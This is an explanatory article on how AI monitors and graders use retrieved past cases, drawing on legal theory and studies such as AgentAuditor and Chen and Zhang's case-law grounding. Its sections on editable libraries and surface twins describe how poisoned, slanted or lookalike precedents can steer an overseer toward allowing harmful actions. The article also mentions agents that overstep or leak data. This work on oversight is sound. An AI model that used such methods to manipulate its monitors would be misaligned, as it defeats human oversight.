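# Retrieved precedents in AI oversight: how past cases correct AI monitors and graders, and how they can be used to steer them

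## How an AI overseer comes to see past cases

A retrieved precedent is a past case and its decision, which software looks up to help an AI model decide a similar new case. Engineers use retrieved precedents in content moderation, where a model decides whether a post stays up, and in supervising AI agents, models that act for a user by running commands, sending messages or changing files.

An overseer is an AI model that judges another system's output or action, and a verdict is its decision on one case. Some overseers are monitors, which allow or block an action, and others are graders, which give a score or a preference.

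### Monitors and graders

*OSGuard* (2026) is a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its monitor receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, then labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. When an action is blocked, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same screen.

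Such monitors are already in everyday use. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one the default for new sessions of its programming agent Claude Code on several subscription plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had hired 1,053 testers and put one dangerous command among each tester's permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison probably overstates the monitor's advantage, because the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, but people who approve requests all day do stop reading them.

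Graders work on finished output. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual forms of the task: giving a score, answering yes or no, picking the better of two responses, or choosing among several options. Developers also train models on such verdicts, so a grader's mistakes can carry over into the trained model. In constitutional AI, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a model judges which of two responses better fits a written principle, and those preferences then shape the model being trained.

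Gu and colleagues write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the item under judgment, *C* is its context (instructions, criteria, examples), ⊕ joins the two into one input, *P* is the language model and *E* is the verdict. A developer can change *C* without changing the model. Any precedents given to the overseer are part of *C*.

As a running example, suppose an AI agent handles a company's email. A message asks it to send the customer file, a spreadsheet of names, addresses and order histories, to an address outside the company for the annual audit. The agent drafts a reply with the file attached, and an overseer must allow or block the email. The request may come from an auditor the company has approved or from a thief who knows how auditors write.

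### Where a written rule runs out

The company's rule is that no customer data leaves the company, except to recipients with authority to receive it. This rule is enough for easy cases, such as refusing a competitor who asks for the file. It helps less with an auditor who writes from a personal address, or with a firm whose contract lapsed last week.

Legal philosophers have argued over this gap for decades, often using an imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the 1958 debate in which H.L.A. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. The park rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's toy car. Hart's opponent, Lon Fuller, went further and denied that the words of a rule could ever settle a case by themselves. Even on Hart's milder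 view, an overseer will face cases that its rules don't clearly settle.

Language models that read the same rule sometimes disagree about it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour and asked whether particular responses complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers built their scenarios to force a choice between two legitimate values, so routine traffic would surely produce less disagreement.

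He et al. used real conversations instead. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five models judge whether responses complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One dissenter in five is a low bar for disagreement. Some of the rules are also very vague (one requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), but overseers often have to apply vague rules in practice.

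Precedent is one of several legal devices that He and colleagues identify for narrowing such ambiguity. Legislatures also amend statutes, and judges share conventions for reading them. The team tested only clearer rules and explicit reading instructions on AI judges, and both reduced disagreement. So a company with an overseer that applies a rule inconsistently should probably review the rule before building a library of cases.

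The other difficulty is fitting a clear rule to messy facts, which better drafting does not remove. The monitor in Claude Code works from more than twenty block rules, a list of exceptions and instructions for reading the user's intent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that staff examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent for that particular action. The auditor's email raises the same problem, because the company did approve an auditor at some point, and the overseer must decide whether that approval covers this file and this address.

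*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested simple filters that block agent actions containing particular strings of text. Adding filters for cloud services raised accuracy from 48% to 56% on 189 realistic actions, but did not help in categories where harmful and harmless actions look alike, because an engineer fixing a fault and a thief collecting passwords can type the same command. Strong language models reached about 84 or 85% on the same actions, so a model that considers an action's purpose can avoid many of the filters' errors, but not all of them.

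### From a new case to a verdict

Retrieval means finding the stored items most similar to a new case and showing them to the judge. The company keeps a precedent library, in which each entry describes a past case and gives its verdict and sometimes the reasons. Before any new case arrives, a separate model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that represents the text. Developers train such models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. When the office agent proposes its email, the same model embeds the proposal.

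Software then measures how close the new list is to each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b* when one treats them as arrows in space:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the arrows' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. For example, with toy embeddings of three numbers, the products for (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) add up to 8 and each arrow has length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1), the products add up to 0, so the similarity is 0. Two identical texts score 1.

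The software ranks the library by this score and returns the *k* most similar entries, called the top-k. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a test of automated moderators, *k* is normally five, and each retrieved case consists of the earlier content and the decision on it. For one dataset of Reddit comments, the search covers only cases from the same community, which is sensible because communities differ so much in what they tolerate.

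A high similarity score means that two descriptions resemble each other, but they may still deserve different verdicts. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, treat distance between embeddings as a reasonable stand-in for relevance, and contrast it with the specialist indexes that lawyers use, which can record details such as jurisdiction. Distance is a poor stand-in in the customer file example if the thief copies the auditor's wording, because the two requests then have nearly the same embedding and retrieval returns the same past cases for both.

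Most often, the software places the retrieved cases in the overseer's input, next to the rule and the new case, and the overseer reads everything before it decides. Yang's system works this way. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with retrieved texts in its input. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips the reading and counts the verdicts on the 16 nearest cases. Chen and Zhang's method falls between these two designs. A person or a model first marks which retrieved cases apply, and in the version with binding precedents, the verdicts on those cases then determine the verdict on the new case.

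After deciding a case, some systems store it with its verdict so that it can serve as a precedent for later decisions. A mistaken verdict can also become a precedent this way, which is why Yang stores a case only when two AI judges agree on it.

### The customer file, without precedents and with three

Without precedents, the overseer has only the rule and the draft email. The email mentions an audit, and auditors can have authority to receive customer data, but nothing in the input shows how the company tells a real auditor from a false one. The overseer will therefore give both the same verdict, either blocking the email out of caution and delaying a real audit, or leniently allowing it and possibly sending the file to a thief.

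Now suppose that retrieval returns these three cases:

| Past case | What the reviewer found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file to an audit firm | The address matched the finance department's register of contractors | Allow |
| Customer file to a tax adviser | The address matched the register | Allow |
| Customer file to someone using an audit firm's name | The address was not in the register, and the firm had made no request | Block |

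An overseer that reads these past cases can see that each decision depended on whether the recipient's address was in the register. It then checks the address on the new email, allowing the file to go to an auditor who is listed and blocking it from a thief who is not.

This depends on whether the overseer can see the register. Precedents can show which fact matters, but they can't supply that fact for a new request. Without the register, the overseer can at best pass the email to a person.

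Counting verdicts gives a different result. Two of the three cases ended in "allow", so a simple majority allows the email, whoever sent it. The problem seems to extend beyond this made-up example. By Yang's figures, copying the verdict of similar past cases was right only about 58% of the time on actions whose danger lies in their purpose. The problem is greatest with surface twins, which look almost alike but deserve opposite verdicts.

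### Four kinds of retrieved material

The register in the example is not a precedent, although the same search software could fetch it. Retrieval can supply at least four kinds of material, and an overseer should use each differently.

| Material | In the customer-file example | Its use to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Last year's email to the auditor, with the verdict "allow" | A decision to follow if the new case is alike in the ways that matter |
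| Reference answer | A model email to an auditor, with the right attachment | A standard to compare the agent's draft against |
| Background document | The register of contractors | Facts about the people and addresses involved |
| Rule | The ban on sending customer data outside, with its exception | A general instruction to apply |

RAG ordinarily retrieves background documents. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit the technique with making answers more factual and easier to keep up to date. Reference answers are older than language-model graders. Gu and colleagues mention BLEU and ROUGE, which automatically score a translation or summary by the words it shares with a reference text.

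*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives an example of retrieving rules without using earlier requests. A forecasting agent requests a store's sales figures, and the system retrieves three relevant rules. The agent reasons that it will only read data, then proceeds and logs its reasoning.

The kinds can overlap. A reference answer with a grade attached is close to a precedent. One condition in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* shows the overseer only the rules that appear in the retrieved violations, so the past cases determine which rules it reads. The distinction still matters when there is an error, because someone can check a false fact in the register against the contract, while an error in a precedent gives the overseer a wrong verdict to follow, from a case that people may never look at again.

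### What an editable library makes possible

Suppose the company decides that auditors must now collect customer files through a secure portal. Someone changes the two "allow" verdicts to "block" and adds a sentence of explanation. When the next audit email arrives, the overseer retrieves the revised precedents and blocks it, without any retraining. Lu and colleagues designed their moderation system to be updated this way because platforms revise their policies far more often than they can sensibly retrain a model.

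Anyone else who can write to the library can make the same kind of edit. A few new entries that record files going safely to the thief's address would push the overseer toward allowing such transfers, even though the model and the written rule hadn't changed. Xu and colleagues point out that, in RAG generally, an attacker who controls the retrieved material doesn't need to change the model or the prompt that the user sees. Security researchers call planting false or slanted entries "poisoning". An insider could have a similar effect without writing anything false, by choosing which true cases to keep.

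Even accurate cases can mislead. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small models that guard a user's files and payments. In one episode, a guard correctly deleted a file after the legal department had lifted a hold on it, then deleted a similar file that was still on hold. One such correct decision cut the share of episodes without a violation from 94.5% to 47.1% in the most affected of 13 models, and made almost no difference in the least affected. The earlier decision was in the guard's own session history, not a library, but an overseer that reads retrieved cases could plausibly make the same mistake.

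A precedent library lets a company correct its AI overseer quickly and cheaply, but it also lets anyone who can edit the library steer the overseer's verdicts. The question is how much of that speed and low cost the company can keep while limiting the steering.

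## What makes a past case a precedent

The company's library stores old cases with their verdicts, but not every stored case should influence a new one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) adopts a definition of precedent that the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart borrowed from the Oxford English Dictionary in 1934. A precedent is an earlier case that people may take as "an example or rule for subsequent cases", or that helps to justify a similar act. Much of the argument about precedent is over whether a past case supplies an example, which shows how someone once decided, or a rule, which states what the next judge should decide.

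### Evidence and authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority. An earlier decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it, such as who the judges were or how much time they had, give good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if it helps to settle what the law is simply because the court made it. A judge can set aside a mistaken decision that has only theoretical authority, but practical authority, in the strong form found in English and American law, obliges later courts to follow even a mistaken decision.

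Binding precedents have practical authority, meaning that the overseer must follow them, while non-binding precedents have at most theoretical authority, as evidence about the right decision. Suppose a careful reviewer allowed an email to the auditor last year. If that decision is non-binding, it suggests that such emails are usually safe, but the overseer can still block one that looks wrong. If it is binding, the overseer must allow every email that is the same in the relevant respects. A language model that only reads retrieved cases is using them as non-binding precedents, because nothing obliges it to follow them.

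According to the encyclopedia, most court decisions create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. By that standard, many cases in the company's library wouldn't count as precedents. A reviewer who matched an address to the register, for example, only established a fact about one email. Suppose another reviewer decided that an audit firm keeps its authority for thirty days after its contract ends, so that it can finish its work. That ruling is more useful to retrieve because it answers a question that will come up again.

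Even a real precedent can be hard to interpret. Lawyers call the part of a ruling that binds later courts the *ratio decidendi*, but judges seldom label it. In the encyclopedia's example, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could cover beverages, consumables, or any article that might injure someone if its maker is careless. A library entry that reads "allow, genuine auditor" is similarly unclear about whether it also covers tax advisers and consultants.

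### The case-based reasoning cycle

AI researchers were building programs that reason from past cases decades before language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define a past case as an earlier situation that a system has recorded in a form it can reuse for new problems. Their survey divides the work into a cycle of four steps, which for the customer file would run as follows:

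1. **Retrieve** the most similar case or cases. The software finds last year's email to the auditor.
2. **Reuse** what they contain. The overseer proposes "allow".
3. **Revise** the proposal after testing it. Someone telephones the audit firm and learns whether it asked for the file.
4. **Retain** whatever will help later. The company stores the email, the corrected verdict and perhaps the reason for the correction.

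Reuse can mean just copying the old answer and ignoring every difference between the cases, an approach Aamodt and Plaza call trivial. Some programs adapt the answer instead. CASEY, which diagnosed heart disease, took the causal explanation of an earlier patient's illness and changed it using rules that depended on how the two patients differed. A program can also reuse the method that produced the old answer. The overseer in the customer-file example did this when it checked the register, as the earlier reviewers had.

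Revision usually takes place outside the program, and it can be slow. A medical treatment may take months to succeed or fail, so Aamodt and Plaza would let the case into the library in the meantime, marked as not yet evaluated. Leaks of customer data can also take months to surface. An overseer that stores each verdict as soon as it decides has skipped revision. Yang's system asks a second AI judge to agree, which catches some errors but doesn't check the verdict against what actually happened.

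### Comparing cases by factors

The cycle depends on finding past cases that resemble the new one in relevant ways. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician whose new patient reminds them of an earlier one. The memory is useful when the two patients share important symptoms rather than just a hair colour.

In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program for American trade-secret disputes. It made the relevant similarities between cases explicit by describing each case with features that lawyers consider relevant. Many of these features vary by degree, such as the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. A later program, CATO, used factors, which are features that are either present or absent and that each favour one side. Prakken explains in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that both programs generated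 the arguments good lawyers on each side would make, but did not pick a winner.

Prakken illustrates such an argument with a company that sues a rival for bribing one of its employees to get a secret. The company had taken security measures, which helps its case. But it had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and anyone could take the product apart to work out its design.

The company cites an earlier case in which the owner of a secret had also taken security measures and won. The rival distinguishes the case, meaning that it points to differences that matter. It argues that the earlier defendant had deceived the owner, and that only the current case involves an easily copied design. The rival then cites a case in which the owner had disclosed the secret to outsiders and lost. The company replies that the information in that case was available elsewhere, and that security measures played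 no part in the case.

An overseer given precedents in this form would see a strong past case for each verdict, with the relevant differences marked. An ordinary top-k search might return five cases that all support the same verdict.

### When a past case settles a new one

HYPO and CATO left open when a precedent actually requires a verdict. The philosopher John Horty proposed an answer in 2011, and Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, treats constraint by past cases at book length. The simplest version, as Prakken sets it out, needs only a comparison of sets. Let *P* be the factors in the precedent that favour its verdict *s*, and *C* the factors that count against it. Let *F* with the subscript *s* be the factors in the new case that favour the same verdict, and *F* with a barred *s* those that favour the opposite one. The precedent forces verdict *s* in the new case if

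$$P \subseteq F_{s} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{\bar{s}} \subseteq C$$

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the new case must have every factor that supported the old verdict, and no opposing factor that the old case lacked. It is then at least as strong a case for that verdict as the precedent was.

The table applies this to two of the company's precedents, with a few details added, and to three new emails that ask for the customer file.

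| Case | Factors for "allow" | Factors for "block" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent A, a real auditor | Address in register; audit due | Sender wants the file today | Allow |
| Precedent B, an impostor | Audit due | Address not in register; firm made no request | Block |
| Email 1 | Address in register; audit due | None | To decide |
| Email 2 | Address in register; audit due | Contract has lapsed | To decide |
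| Email 3 | Audit due | Address not in register; sender wants the file today | To decide |

Email 1 has both factors that supported "allow" in Precedent A and no factors against it, so Precedent A forces "allow". Email 1 lacks the time pressure found in Precedent A, but that difference only strengthens the case for "allow".

The lapsed contract in Email 2 is an opposing factor that Precedent A lacked, so Precedent A no longer settles the matter. Precedent B doesn't either, because neither of its reasons for blocking is present in Email 2. Since nothing in the library determines the verdict, the overseer should probably ask a person.

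Neither precedent settles Email 3. Precedent A can't force "allow", because the address isn't in the register. Precedent B can't force "block", because its supporting factors include the discovery that the firm had made no request, and nobody has yet asked the firm about Email 3. The simple version treats every factor that supported a verdict as if the verdict had needed it.

Horty's other version, the reason model, avoids this by recording which factors the judge considered sufficient. If the reviewer of Precedent B wrote "blocked because the address is not in the register", then *P* contains only that factor. Email 3 has that factor, and its only opposing factor, the audit being due, was already present in Precedent B, so the precedent now forces "block". A company therefore has good grounds to store reasons along with verdicts. The writer of those reasons has a lot of power, since a single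 sentence decided how many future emails Precedent B would block.

The method gives an overseer no guidance if two reviewers weigh the same factors in opposite ways, because the library is then inconsistent and the reason model, as Prakken defines it, forces both verdicts. Someone also has to identify the factors. Prakken observes that it is often hard to tell which side a particular value favours, and proposes a model that requires knowing only which side an increase in the value favours. For example, the company may not know whether a file of 200 customers favours blocking, but it can be sure that a file of 20,000 favours blocking more.

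### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A court can follow a precedent by applying its ruling to the new case, or distinguish it by declining to apply the ruling because the facts differ in some further way, even though the ruling's wording covers them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee gives away trust property without the right to do so, and a court rules that the recipient must return it. A later court might distinguish that case and excuse a recipient from returning the property if they had already relied on the gift, perhaps by using it as security for a loan.

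Distinguishing has two formal limits. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and add to them, and it must still give the old result in the old case. For Email 2, the overseer could adopt the ruling "allow the file to a registered auditor when an audit is due, unless the contract has lapsed". This keeps both conditions from Precedent A and still gives the result "allow" in that case.

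Overruling goes further and ends a precedent's authority. Courts can't overrule the courts above them, and a court usually needs more reason to overrule its own earlier decision than believing the decision was wrong. The United States Supreme Court still occasionally overrules its own decisions. Caputo quotes its 2022 abortion decision, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which described following precedent as "a norm but not an inexorable command".

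In a precedent library, the closest equivalent to overruling a case is changing its stored verdict from "allow" to "block". Legal systems let only particular courts overrule precedents and require them to explain their reasons publicly, but in a carelessly run library, anyone who can log in to the database can change a verdict.

### What an embedding search leaves out

An embedding search performs only a small part of this work.

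| Task | What it requires | Does an embedding search do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve candidates | A measure of similarity | Yes, by closeness of the embeddings |
| Identify the relevant factors | A view of which facts matter | No |
| Follow or distinguish | A comparison of those factors | No |
| Revise | Knowledge of what happened afterwards | No |
| Overrule | Authority to withdraw a case | No; the case stays until someone edits or removes it |

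The overseer or a person has to do whatever the search does not, or it goes undone. Software that only counts the retrieved cases' verdicts follows every case without distinguishing any. The marking step in Chen and Zhang's method allows for distinguishing, but to save labour they ask only whether a case applies, not why. They also describe precedents as cases that share the new case's verdict. This makes the step partly circular, because a judge needs some idea of the right verdict before marking the cases that are supposed to determine it.

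Aamodt and Plaza made a similar distinction in 1994 between programs that match cases on their surface descriptions and programs that use knowledge of the subject to explain why two cases match. CASEY was of the second kind. It filed patients mainly under the internal heart states that explained their symptoms, and only secondarily under the symptoms themselves. A comparable library for the office agent would file emails under the recipient's source of authority. Modern embeddings capture far more meaning than the surface matching of 1994, but they still measure only overall resemblance.

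### Surface twins

Retrieval is based on the premise that similar cases deserve similar verdicts. That is hard to dispute if "similar" means alike in every relevant respect, but an embedding search looks for cases with similar descriptions instead. For many decisions this does little harm. Two comments full of the same insults probably both break a forum's rules, even if a few words differ.

The search does more harm with surface twins, which are cases that look alike but need different verdicts, such as an auditor's request and a thief's copy of it. Suppose Email 3 differs from the email in Precedent A by a single letter in the address. The search will almost certainly rank Precedent A first, although its verdict is "allow" and Email 3 should be blocked. Precedent B, whose entry mostly describes a reviewer's telephone call to a firm, may rank much lower.

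Retrieving more cases won't necessarily help. If the library holds forty real audit requests and one fraud, the five nearest cases may well all be labeled "allow". Average accuracy can also hide the problem, because ordinary senders rarely produce a misleading lookalike by accident, while a thief has a strong reason to produce one on purpose.

PROTOS, another program in Aamodt and Plaza's survey, stored links between neighbouring cases that differed in only one or a few features. When a match looked weak, it followed these links to find a better one. A link between Precedents A and B, labelled "address in register", could help because a search that found either one would also return the other and the fact that separates them. People would have to create such links for the pairs that matter.

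Researchers at the University of Washington have produced such neighbours deliberately. As Caputo describes their method, experts name a feature that matters, such as a user's age, and a language model writes versions of a case that differ only in that feature. People then judge how an AI should respond to each version. If their answers differ between minors and adults, an overseer can learn from the set that age matters and roughly at what age the answer changes. It would learn much less from the cases about minors alone.

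### Alignment as adjudication

Caputo argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, faces the same difficulty as legislation. In both, people must write instructions in advance, in ordinary language, for powerful decision-makers who will encounter situations nobody foresaw. The instruction "be fair", for example, doesn't settle what is fair in a new dispute. Courts use decided cases to fill in the meaning of general rules, and Caputo thinks AI developers should do the same.

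The essay builds on two legal theorists, Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein. Dworkin held that judges should find the principles that fit past decisions and show the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares this approach to constitutional AI. Sunstein held that lawyers mostly reason from one case to another and rely on low-level principles. His theory helped inspire the Washington group's work.

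Caputo would combine principles with decided cases. Members of the public would choose the principles, a model would generate hard cases under each one, and people would decide those cases. Later decisions would have to be consistent with theirs. People who start from different principles may still reach the same verdict, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, two reviewers can agree to block an email to a stranger even if one is worried about privacy and the other about fraud.

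The comparison with legal precedent works better for retrieved cases than for the models themselves. Caputo treats a model's training data as its precedents, but nobody can normally trace a verdict to the training example that produced it, let alone distinguish or overrule that example. Anyone can inspect, dispute or delete a retrieved case. Even so, courts have opposing parties who argue over which precedents apply and higher courts that correct mistakes, and an overseer with a search tool has neither unless someone builds them.

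The proposal is also untested. When Caputo first wrote the essay in April 2024, nobody had used the Washington group's method to train or align a language model. Caputo calls for experiments to find out which combination works, and discloses having since begun work with the group.

### Two objections to precedent

One objection to precedent in any setting is that it preserves mistakes. Individuals usually reconsider earlier decisions they come to doubt, but a court bound by precedent has to repeat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no consensus on whether this has a rational basis. The usual defence is that precedent makes decisions stable and predictable, which helps people plan around them.

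That defence is weaker for an AI overseer, which can reconsider a case in seconds. The risk is also greater if the overseer stores its own verdicts. Suppose it wrongly allows one email, then follows that case twice and stores the results. The library now holds three wrong entries, enough for a majority of the five nearest cases. Chen and Zhang's method assumes that past judgments are reliable. Courts assume this too, but they can overrule past judgments, and a library needs some way to do the same.

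The other objection is that the precedent may not decide the new case. Sunstein himself points out that any two things are alike in countless ways, so a judge "needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences" before drawing an analogy. Hart had made a similar point with the example of a father who takes off his hat before entering a church, to teach his son to do the same. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. If a rule has to pick out the relevant features, that rule may decide the case, and citing a precedent may only hide the rule.

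Sunstein answers that general principles restrain judges even less. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein thought this principle was so broad that it let Holmes pass over the precedents that should have constrained the decision. Caputo notes that Sunstein later accepted that analogy needs some theory behind it.

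The objection is strong in the customer-file example. All three original precedents amount to "check the register", and the company could write that rule down instead. The rule would be shorter than three cases and easier to check, and nobody could slant it by choosing which cases to store. The argument for precedents is stronger in situations like the lapsed contract, where experienced reviewers might agree on many emails before any of them could state a rule that covered all the emails.

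## How much retrieved precedents improve verdicts

A library of experienced reviewers' decisions should hold knowledge that a written rule leaves out. Researchers have tested this mainly in content moderation and in judging records of what AI agents did. They report large improvements, often 15 percentage points or more, but these combine three benefits. Past cases can supply local knowledge, meaning how a particular community or company decides. They can make an overseer more consistent, giving the same verdict whenever the same case comes up. They also let people correct an overseer without retraining it. The evidence is good for local knowledge, fairly good for correction and limited for consistency.

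### Local knowledge

Chen and Zhang ran the clearest comparison of past cases with written rules, using existing judgments from five groups. Three were the Reddit communities Games, Coronavirus and AmItheAsshole (where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute). For these, the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment, and the right answer was what the community's moderators had done. The other two groups had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. People in both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only those in one group had been targets of them. For each of these groups, the right answer was its average rating, rounded to a whole number.

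Ninety-five people took part, 35 from Reddit and 60 from a paid survey platform. Some had the written rules beside each item, while others had the 15 most similar past cases from the same group. In the second condition, people marked which cases applied, and the most common verdict among those cases became the decision. Chen and Zhang then repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model one past case at a time and had it classify only whether the case was relevant. Software then counted the verdicts from the relevant cases.

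| Group | People: gain over rules (points) | Language model: gain over rules (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The comparison slightly favors past cases over rules. Both groups of toxicity raters shared one list of rules, which could not have suited both because the researchers had picked the groups for rating differently. The past cases, however, came from each group's own ratings. The Reddit tests used each community's published rules, which leave out much of what its moderators know. Someone who understood these differences could have written better rules, and clearer rules did reduce disagreement among AI judges in tests by He and colleagues. But communities rarely have anyone with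 the time to write down what they know, and they already have a record of old decisions.

Some of the samples are also small. The Coronavirus result for people comes from a single batch of ten comments, so the true gain could be far from 23 points. The Games result comes from two batches.

AmItheAsshole is the exception in both columns. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are unusually permissive and tend to leave doubtful comments up, even when they suspect a story is invented. Past cases may have less to clarify in a community that tolerates ambiguity. Chen and Zhang did not have enough data to test this explanation.

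### Examples and binding precedents

People who saw past cases also made their own decision at the end, and they could ignore the cases they had just marked. This let Chen and Zhang check whether showing someone relevant cases as examples is enough.

In four groups, people had just read 15 similar cases, but their free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from the written rules. Accuracy improved significantly only when the marked cases were binding. The pattern was reversed in AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were significantly more accurate than decisions made from the rules, by 20 points, and binding precedents brought no significant gain.

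Perhaps people are better at recognising similar comments than at setting aside their own taste. A participant might see that a rude joke resembles three jokes that the moderators removed, and still vote to keep it because it is funny. Binding precedents remove that choice. However, with such a small sample, a non-significant result does not prove that examples are useless. The study also compared each method with the rules, but did not report a direct test of one method against the other.

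The larger gap is that Chen and Zhang never tested free decisions with the language model, because they couldn't fit all 15 cases into its input. Today's models can fit far more, and most systems that retrieve precedents let the overseer read them and decide freely. So the best evidence that cases beat rules comes from a design that most overseers don't use.

### Cases with reasons

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the more common design, in which a language model reads past cases before deciding. Its overseer reads a record of an agent's actions and labels it safe or unsafe.

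To build the memory of past cases, a language model describes each past record by its setting, the type of risk and how the agent behaved. Software groups similar records and picks the most typical one from each group. For each one, people supply the correct verdict and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. When a new record arrives, the software finds the eight stored cases with the most similar text, reranks them by the three descriptions, and shows the judge the top three with their reasoning.

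The main test set was R-Judge, which has 564 agent records. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking judged 81.2% of them correctly without the memory and 96.1% with a memory of just 24 cases. Human experts averaged 95.7% on a sample of 50 records. The memory improved accuracy for all ten models in the study on each of the five test sets in the main comparison. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably gain less because they are more accurate to begin with.

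Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which of them mattered.

| What Gemini saw besides the new record | Accuracy on R-Judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 77.8% |
| Three similar cases with verdicts but no reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three random cases with reasoning | 82.8% |
| All 24 cases with reasoning | 72.0% |
| Three similar cases with reasoning | 96.1% |

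Similar cases with verdicts but no explanations added only two points, which fits Chen and Zhang's finding that people gained little from cases shown as examples. Nearly all of the improvement required both similar cases and written explanations. The explanation probably helps the judge see which feature of the old case decided it, much as a recorded reason lets a precedent settle more cases in Horty's model. The judge did worse when shown everything in the memory than when shown nothing, so more precedents aren't always better.

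The 96.1% figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from several settings compared on R-Judge itself. Choosing the same number of stored cases with k-means, a standard method of grouping data, gave 87.0% accuracy. Using longer or shorter embeddings from the same model gave 93.6% and 91.7%. Since the choice of 24 cases changed accuracy by nine points, whoever fills a small library also has a lot of influence over how well it works.

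The judge seems to have learned mostly how to examine an agent's record, and only partly where these particular experts drew the line. In another experiment, the team used the memory built from R-Judge on two test sets of their own, one about agents' accidental harms and one about deliberate attacks on agents. On the first, Gemini's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 86.1%, compared with 90.9% when the memory came from that same test set, so the R-Judge cases produced about four fifths of the gain. On the second, they produced about three fifths. Better general instructions might achieve some of the same improvement, but the team did not test this.

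Their clearest evidence for local knowledge comes from 1,476 records that they labelled twice. In one borderline record, a user wants to get round a filter that blocks pirated films, and the agent refuses to give links but explains how private networks work. The experts called such records unsafe under a strict standard and safe under a lenient one. Without stored cases, Gemini agreed with 68.0% of the strict labels and 82.6% of the lenient ones. With 72 stored cases labelled under the matching standard, it agreed with 91.3% and 91.4%, so the cases moved the judge towards the chosen standard. But Gemini without cases used the same general prompt for both standards, and adding a sentence such as "when in doubt, call it unsafe" might have closed part of the gap.

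A memory this small is also sensitive to mistakes. Mislabeling 6 of the 24 stored cases lowered accuracy to 83.3%, which removed most of the benefit. With half the labels wrong, the judge did worse than it had with no memory. In a harsher test, replacing one of the three cases shown to the judge with a false case containing misleading reasoning lowered accuracy to 82.7%.

Precedents also make each verdict take longer to compute, because the judge has more to read. The open model QwQ-32B took 5.8 hours on a single high-end chip to judge the R-Judge records with the memory, and 2.7 hours without it. For a small model, ordinary training worked better. Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.3% with the memory, while a version trained by other researchers on 4,000 labelled records reached 81.4%. However, the memory needed only 24 labelled records, which a few people could check in an afternoon.

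*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design in a benchmark that tests whether agents misbehave under workplace pressure, for example when a supervisor demands that they skip an approval. Three judges look for leaked information, destructive operations and badly done work. Each has its own memory of 238 to 477 cases with experts' reasons, and reads the three most similar before deciding. On 200 records per judge, half of them safe, the judges agreed with human experts 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of the time.

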